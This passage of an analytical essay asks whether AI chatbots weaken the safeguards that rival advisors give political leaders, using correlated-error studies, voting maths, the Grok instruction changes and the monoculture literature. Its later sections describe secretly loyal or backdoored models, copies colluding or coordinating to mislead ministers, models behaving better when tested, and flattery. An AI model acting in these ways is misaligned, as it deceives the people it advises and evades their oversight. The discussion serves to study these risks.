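Later measurements suggest that choosing leading models from different companies does little to make their errors more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. Adding open-weight models therefore brought in more independent evidence,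 but it did not always improve the majority's verdict because those models were less accurate.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, reports that the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated over 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. It would therefore be wrong to assume that all AI advisors make the same mistakes. How independent two models are seems to depend on the pair and the task, so a minister's staff would have to measure it on the kinds of questions she asks.

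A minister who consults several chatbots would do better to treat any disagreement as a reason to call a lawyer than to go with the majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A minister who counted votes would therefore often reject a correct answer that at least one chatbot had given.

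That still leaves the questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed together on 3.3 per cent of one set of questions, when the correlation between pairs of models would have predicted only 0.11 per cent. On a harder set the figures were 3.0 and 0.5 per cent. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 16 and six such questions, but the gap remained when the researchers used one model from each company. If the models also agreed on the wrong answer, the minister would see no disagreement to prompt her to call her lawyer.

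By the test for a difference in kind, when models share errors, adding more models of the same sort cannot restore the safeguard that rival advisors provide, but adding a different sort of advisor can. An official who has spent a week at the hospital may know that half its beds are closed for repairs, which no model could have learned from its training text. As long as a leader has such people, AI has weakened this safeguard but has not defeated it.

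### Whether AI advisors might collude

AI advisors that could expose one another might still not do it. Collina and colleagues' guarantee covers only advisors that act separately, because their proof relies on each advisor being free to switch to honest advice if that would benefit it. The proof might not apply to advisors that can make one another stick to a misleading story.

Studies of pricing have found something like this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the others temporarily cut theirs too, which made the cut unprofitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues found that language models asked to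 set prices also chose high ones, although nobody had told them to collude.

Sellers all profit from high prices and can see at once when another seller undercuts them, whereas advisors who wanted to mislead a minister would need a common aim and might not see one another's advice. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI advisors would jointly deceive a leader, so there is little direct evidence either way. Copies of one model are a special worry because they could do so without exchanging messages, if each reasoned in the same way from the same briefing and decided to leave out the same fact.

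Human advisors collude too, as George's unanimous recommendations show, but they usually have to meet first, and any of them may later reveal it. With chatbots, the minister's staff could plant ten mistakes in a draft by one system and count how many another reports. Missing most of them would be a clear warning, but reporting most of them would be less reassuring, since models can behave better in tests.

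### Testing an official against a chatbot

The hospital minister began with a single briefing from one official. AI could give a leader in that position a rival advisor. She can ask a chatbot whether the official's figure looks reasonable, and fear of offending him won't affect its answer.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, modelled what happens when the official expects the minister to consult a chatbot as well. Suppose the right grant is £50 million, which is also the minister's own guess and what the chatbot would recommend, but the official wants her to pay £60 million. She gives equal weight to her own guess and to each recommendation she hears. If she never consults the chatbot, the official recommends £70 million, and she pays the average of 50 and 70, which is £60 million. If she always consults it, he recommends £80 million, and she still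 pays £60 million, the average of 50, 50 and 80.

He has more trouble if he does not know whether she will ask. If she consults the chatbot half the time, his best recommendation is about £73.1 million. She then pays £61.5 million when she doesn't ask and £57.7 million when she does. In general, if she asks with probability p, his average squared miss is

p(1 − p)t² / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p) × (r − S)²

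where r is the sum he wants, S is what the chatbot says, and t is the chatbot's weight compared with the combined weight of his advice and her own guess (here, one half). The miss is zero when p is 0 or 1. It is largest somewhere in between, and it grows if she trusts the chatbot more.

An official can often predict a chatbot's answer by asking it the same question himself, which he could not do with a rival colleague. The minister would get real protection only if she were unpredictable about when she asks, or gave the chatbot information that the official lacks. Even then, the protection in this example is modest, because £57.7 million is still far above the right sum.

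The model probably makes the official's task too easy. Its minister blends the figures she hears and never wonders why her official says £80 million when the chatbot says £50 million. A more suspicious minister would ask him, and he would have to defend a figure that was £30 million too high. The chatbot may also be wrong, and if the official wants her to settle on the true sum, his exaggeration protects her from its mistake.

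Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people, taking part through a university course, played city managers and made forecasts. The researchers wrote the advice in advance and gave it labels such as "enterprise AI" and "personal AI". When participants saw both kinds, they gave 35 per cent of the weight to their own first guess, 37 per cent to the enterprise AI and 28 per cent to the personal AI. So they blended advice roughly as the model assumes.

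Few of them made much effort to get a second opinion. When they had to type a four-character code to see the personal AI's advice, they obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds. With a ten-character code and eight seconds to enter it, this fell to 20 per cent, partly because many tried and failed. Across all ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 never obtained the advice and three always did. If ministers have similarly fixed habits, an official who has worked with one for a year probably knows whether she will ask for a second opinion, which is all he needs to know in the model.

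### Staff who can refuse

A leader who replaces her officials with AI, rather than just testing them against a chatbot, loses people who can object, resign or tell somebody else. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next official in line dismissed Cox, but the refusals had shown the country that something was badly wrong. Within days, after a public outcry, Nixon agreed to give up tapes he had been withholding, and he soon had to accept a new prosecutor.

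*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies this concern to government as a whole. It argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders. If AI takes over much of the work and produces much of the tax revenue, a government has less reason to keep its citizens content, and citizens have less power to resist by withdrawing their cooperation. This could happen without anyone planning it, if each ministry replaced its staff for sensible reasons, such as cost, without recognizing that the need for human staff had been a check on the government.

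*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers leaders and others who might deliberately make AI systems loyal to particular people. It argues that people who wanted to seize power have always needed help from many others, some of whom could refuse. AI staff might remove this obstacle. A head of state could openly commission systems that obey him instead of the law. Or someone with access to a model's training could make it secretly loyal to a particular person, so that it served a ministry faithfully until that person needed it. Marks and colleagues' experiment suggests that the ministry might never notice.

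A secret loyalty would also undermine rivalry between AI advisors. If one person had planted the same loyalty in the systems that drafted the minister's briefing, checked it and summarised the objections, the minister would appear to have three advisors but would have only one. Guillaume could spy on Brandt, but he could not also have supplied the finance ministry's advice and the opposition's criticism.

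One reply is that human staff and courts are still there. The leaders known to have consulted chatbots had people around them who could contradict them, and when Lee published Gemini's answer, his opponents soon published others. In the dispute over White House records, a judge ruled against the administration. Governments could also require AI staff to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. An AI that reliably refused might be a better check than the third official in line at Nixon's Justice Department, who fired the Watergate special prosecutor after his two superiors refused to.

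This reply is strong about the present, but it depends on how many of those people stay. Courts act only when somebody brings a case, and the evidence often comes from insiders such as John Dean. Judges also decide whether closing a hospital was lawful, not whether it was wise. An AI may refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls its training can change what it refuses. If a minister replaces her analysts and later finds that she needs someone to question the chatbot, she may have to wait years for new analysts to learn how hospitals work.

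## One system advising many decision-makers

A minister without analysts may still have colleagues who can stop her. If a chatbot persuades the health minister to close a hospital, she usually has to persuade the finance and transport ministers too, and their own advisors may have told them something different. Rushing counted this among the limits on human advisors. But the same chatbot could have advised every minister. This would matter even if it influenced each minister no more than an official does.

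### Nine officials and one vote

Suppose nine officials vote on whether to close a hospital. Each votes as her advisor recommends, and every advisor is wrong on one question in ten. If the officials have nine separate advisors whose mistakes are unrelated, the majority goes wrong only when at least five advisors are wrong at once. The probability of this is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009, for k from 5 to 9

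where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k advisors out of nine. That is about 0.09 per cent. If all nine officials consult the same advisor, the majority goes wrong whenever that advisor does, which is 10 per cent of the time. If they share an advisor on half of the questions and have separate ones on the rest, the figure is about 5 per cent.

| How the nine get their advice | How often the majority gets bad advice | Average number who get bad advice |
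|---|---|---|
| Nine separate advisors | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| Three unrelated systems, each advising three officials | 2.8% | 0.9 |
| One system advising four officials, separate advisors for the other five | 4.1% | 0.9 |
| One advisor shared on half of the questions | 5.0% | 0.9 |
| One system advising five or more officials | 10% | 0.9 |

These arrangements differ only in the votes. The average is the same in every row, so a study that followed any single official would find no difference between the arrangements.

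The protection in the top row comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters decide independently between two options, and each has the same better-than-chance probability of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out these conditions and examines what happens when one opinion leader sways the voters. A shared advisor breaks the condition of independence, so if every official voted as the same system advised, a group of 999 would be wrong as often as a group of nine.

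One system's mistakes cannot decide the vote alone while it advises four officials, but they can once it advises a fifth, and further users make no difference. By the test for a difference in kind, a system that advises five or more officials defeats the safeguard of having many people vote, because adding more officials who consult it would not help, however many were added. Adding advisors would help, as the row with three systems shows.

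The officials might not notice that they had lost this protection. With separate advisors, all nine would agree only 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). With one advisor they would always agree, and the cabinet would seem well run. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that among twenty independent advisors who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisors dissent 61 per cent of the time. Too little disagreement can therefore be a sign that advisors are not independent, though easy questions also produce agreement.

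### The same mistake in every office

A system that advises many leaders could mislead them all through a mistake, through a slant that somebody gave it, or because its copies act together. Researchers know more about mistakes than about the other two causes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgement. They called this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. People had compared it to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives, but this harm can occur without any such shock.

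In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each need a director, and only one of three applicants is good. A human panel ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. An algorithm does better, ranking her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent. The hospitals choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

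If both hospitals use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so one of them gets the good applicant 85 per cent of the time. If each uses its own panel, the hospital that chooses first gets her 60 per cent of the time. When it misses her, the other panel judges the remaining applicants independently and picks her 70 per cent of the time, because there is one fewer weak applicant. One of the two hospitals therefore hires her 88 per cent of the time. Yet each hospital does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both switch and both end up worse off. They would get her most often, 91 per cent of the time, if only one of them used the algorithm.

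How much this matters depends on the setting. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) found that the harm to employers grows when many firms compete. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results improve drastically when firms act strategically on the algorithm's output instead of just following it, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concluded that the overall loss does not seem grave in its model of hiring. All of this work concerns people competing for the same things. Governments often don't compete this way, though they sometimes do, as when they bid for the same vaccines.

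In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied the people affected by such decisions. Suppose three benefits offices each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of claims. If their errors are unrelated, one claimant in a thousand is wrongly refused by all three, but if they share a system, one in ten is. Bommasani and colleagues measure this by dividing the actual rate by the rate that unrelated errors would produce, which gives 100 here. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, but to their surprise, building on the same general-purpose model did not always raise it.

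Newer studies suggest that the later stages of training, which rely on raters' preferences, make language models more alike. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested ten model families on hiring decisions and found that this training made the models agree more and was associated with fewer callbacks for older applicants. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between the errors of a model's copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75 after training on preferred answers. In a simulated betting market, ten copies of a smaller model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to hardly more. The study used modest models and questions from a quiz about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to a chatbot advising a minister.

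Two studies look at decisions closer to those leaders make. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. If everyone on a board moves in the same direction, their errors no longer cancel out. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to ChatGPT, Claude and other models. The models mostly recommended standing out from competitors over competing on price, and helping workers over replacing them, whatever the company's circumstances. Levina (2026) described the choices as almost uniform across thousands of simulations. The advice to stand out partly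 defeats itself, because a company can hardly stand out by following advice that all its competitors also get.

Shared advice doesn't have to produce shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than new evidence would explain. The study could easily have missed a small effect, and its forecasters had little reason to copy the models because they were considerably better at forecasting. In *Tool and Trainer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that, among medical novices diagnosing lung cancer from scans, those who had used AI on earlier cases later shared fewer mistakes when they worked without it.

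Agreement alone is also weak evidence of monoculture. Jo (2026) argued in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they think independent answers would look like. If a question is hard, many advisors will get it wrong independently.

### A slant for every user at once

In July 2025 xAI changed the political answers of the public version of Grok by rewriting its standing instructions. The New York Times recreated earlier versions by restoring xAI's instructions from different dates, then asked each version 41 political questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016. The version of 16 May replied that it could not answer without neutral statistics. In June Musk publicly promised to fix Grok after it described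 right-wing violence as deadlier, and by 6 July xAI was instructing it to be "politically incorrect". That version answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly those on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, as FlowingData (2025) noted, so xAI's control over the direction was imperfect. xAI's version for businesses ran without these instructions and gave more neutral answers, so a ministry would need to know which version it had.

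Changing the instructions takes very few people. In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results containing claims that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI blamed one employee's unapproved edit. After the South African episode in May, xAI admitted that somebody had bypassed its review of such edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Someone who wanted to slant a vote of nine officials with separate human advisors would have to recruit five of those advisors. If each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time, and any who refused could report the attempt.

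Grok may be unusual, since Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok's politics had shifted noticeably with Washington's. But companies can also change answers less visibly. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe their system for asking chatbots the same questions every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions related to abortion, and a week later its refusals returned to normal. Metaxa and Engler could not prove why. Someone who asked only during that week could not have known that the answers had changed.

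A slant can be widespread even if nobody ordered it. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 per cent. Even Grok leaned left more often than not, but Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of cases.

### Copies that act together

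Coordination between copies of an AI advisor could be harder to detect than an error or a bias. Suppose one copy warns the health minister that a hospital will lose patients because its bus service is about to end, while another warns the transport minister that the bus service will lose passengers because the hospital is about to close. If the ministers respond by closing the hospital and ending the bus service, both warnings come true, and staff who later check either one will find it accurate.

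A shared slant is present in every office, so testing the chatbot in one office could reveal it. To detect the trick in this example, somebody would have to compare the two conversations. A human aide who worked for both ministers could play the same trick, but the ministers would know they shared an aide.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated an attack on another company although nobody had told them to work together. There is no public evidence that AI advisors have coordinated to steer leaders. To do that, copies of an advisor would also have to favour the same outcome.

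### Estimates, ratings and consultants

Many leaders have relied on the same human source before. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies gave Congress a joint estimate on Iraq shortly before it voted to authorise war. Hundreds of legislators received the claim that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories, which came largely from one defector who had invented them. But the legislators knew they all had the same text. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement about Iraq's nuclear programme in the estimate, and a Senate committee could later examine every judgement in it.

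Credit-rating agencies reached even more decision-makers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks, pension funds and regulators around the world relied on ratings from three firms. The official American inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Issuers of the securities also paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. In 2010 Congress ordered federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. Governments have already had to reduce their dependence on a shared advisor, although Congress did not limit how many investors could use one agency.

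A consultancy comes closer to a chatbot because it advises each client privately. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers who studied business dilemmas compared a language model to a junior consultant, and suggested that AI might present "an old problem in a new medium". Consultancies can also advise both sides of a decision. In 2022 a congressional committee reported that McKinsey consultants had worked for the American drug regulator and for opioid manufacturers, some of them at the same time. However, a consultancy has to send people to each client, and those people are expensive, differ in their opinions and can testify about what they did.

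A chatbot can hold a private, tailored conversation with every user, whereas an estimate or a rating is the same for everyone and a consultancy tailors its advice for far fewer people. A chatbot could tell the health minister that closing a hospital would help nurses, the finance minister that it would save money and the transport minister that it would simplify the bus network. When the ministers met, they would seem to have reached the same conclusion for three separate reasons. Readers of the Iraq estimate, by contrast, knew that they shared a source. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated related pieces of evidence as independent even when the connection was not hidden.

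The ministers could partly protect themselves by saying which system each had used. They would then know not to treat their agreement as three independent opinions, but they would still lack a second opinion. Comparing notes exposes a courtier who flatters both sides, but here it might only reassure them. Someone outside their offices would need to ask the same system the question repeatedly, without any minister's details, and publish the answers. This is close to the monitoring Metaxa and Engler propose, and it has no obvious human precedent. By the test, shared mistakes are an old problem that AI could make much larger, while private conversation on this scale is the stronger candidate for a difference in kind.

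### Different models and varying answers

Leaders don't all use the same system. Kyle used ChatGPT, Kristersson used ChatGPT and Le Chat, Lee quoted Gemini and Trump asked Grok. The Korea Times reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare. This variety does protect against shared errors, but Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models make many of the same ones, so three systems would probably protect nine officials less than one would expect from the 2.8 per cent figure. Variety between countries also does little to protect a cabinet whose government has bought the same system for every ministry.

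The other reply is that one model can answer the same question differently, partly because chatbots increasingly draw on what they remember about each user, as Metaxa and Engler point out. Nine officials who consulted one chatbot might therefore get several different answers.

Whether variation in a chatbot's answers helps depends on which questions it gets wrong. Suppose it is always right on four-fifths of questions but wrong half the time on the rest, which are difficult, so that it is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. If nine officials each asked it a difficult question, they would get a mixture of answers, and the majority would be wrong half the time. Across all questions, the majority would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as if the answers never varied. But the officials would see a split vote on the questions where they needed a specialist.

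Begin and colleagues tested something similar by making a model's answers more random. Its copies' errors became less alike, but ten copies were still worth only about 1.7 independent forecasters, and adding even more randomness made the answers less accurate. Mixing in another company's model worked better, raising the figure to about 2.2.

### Advice that rivals could share

Having one system advise many decision-makers could also be useful. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that AI advisors could help rival governments and companies avoid a danger that threatens all of them. His main example is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable AI systems and progress runs out of control. Each rival might prefer that nobody race towards it, but race anyway for fear that another will get there first.

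Goldhaber's three conditions are that people trust their AI advisors, that the advisors deserve this trust by using reliable methods to find out what is true, and that they share enough standards of reasoning for different advisors and people to trust one another's conclusions. If the danger is real, each government's advisor would then warn against racing. Each government would also know that the others were hearing the same warning, so it would have less reason to fear that they would race. He insists that nobody may decide the answer in advance, because an advisor built to promote a policy would lose the trust that makes coordination possible.

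He also lists reasons for doubt. The advisors might flatter their users, AI companies might train them to play down catastrophic risks, and people might be unable to tell truthful systems from those that only claim to be. Good advisors might also take longer to build than merely powerful ones, or gradually displace the people they advise.

The main difficulty is that these governments could not tell a shared mistake from a shared discovery. They would also be unwise to trust a rival's system if its owner could change the answers overnight, as xAI did. Goldhaber's proposal works better if the governments share standards but use separate systems. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of human forecasters, offers some support. It found that forecasters who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Members of the same team,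 who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15 per cent more often than forecasters from different teams. People can apparently share a method without making the same mistakes, but training made mistakes more alike in the models that Begin and colleagues studied.

Rival governments have sought advice from the same group of human experts before. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of monitoring stations could detect nuclear tests. Their report helped start negotiations on a test ban that autumn. A few months later, the United States presented new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and Soviet negotiators objected to reopening the question. The treaty the governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but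 not underground.
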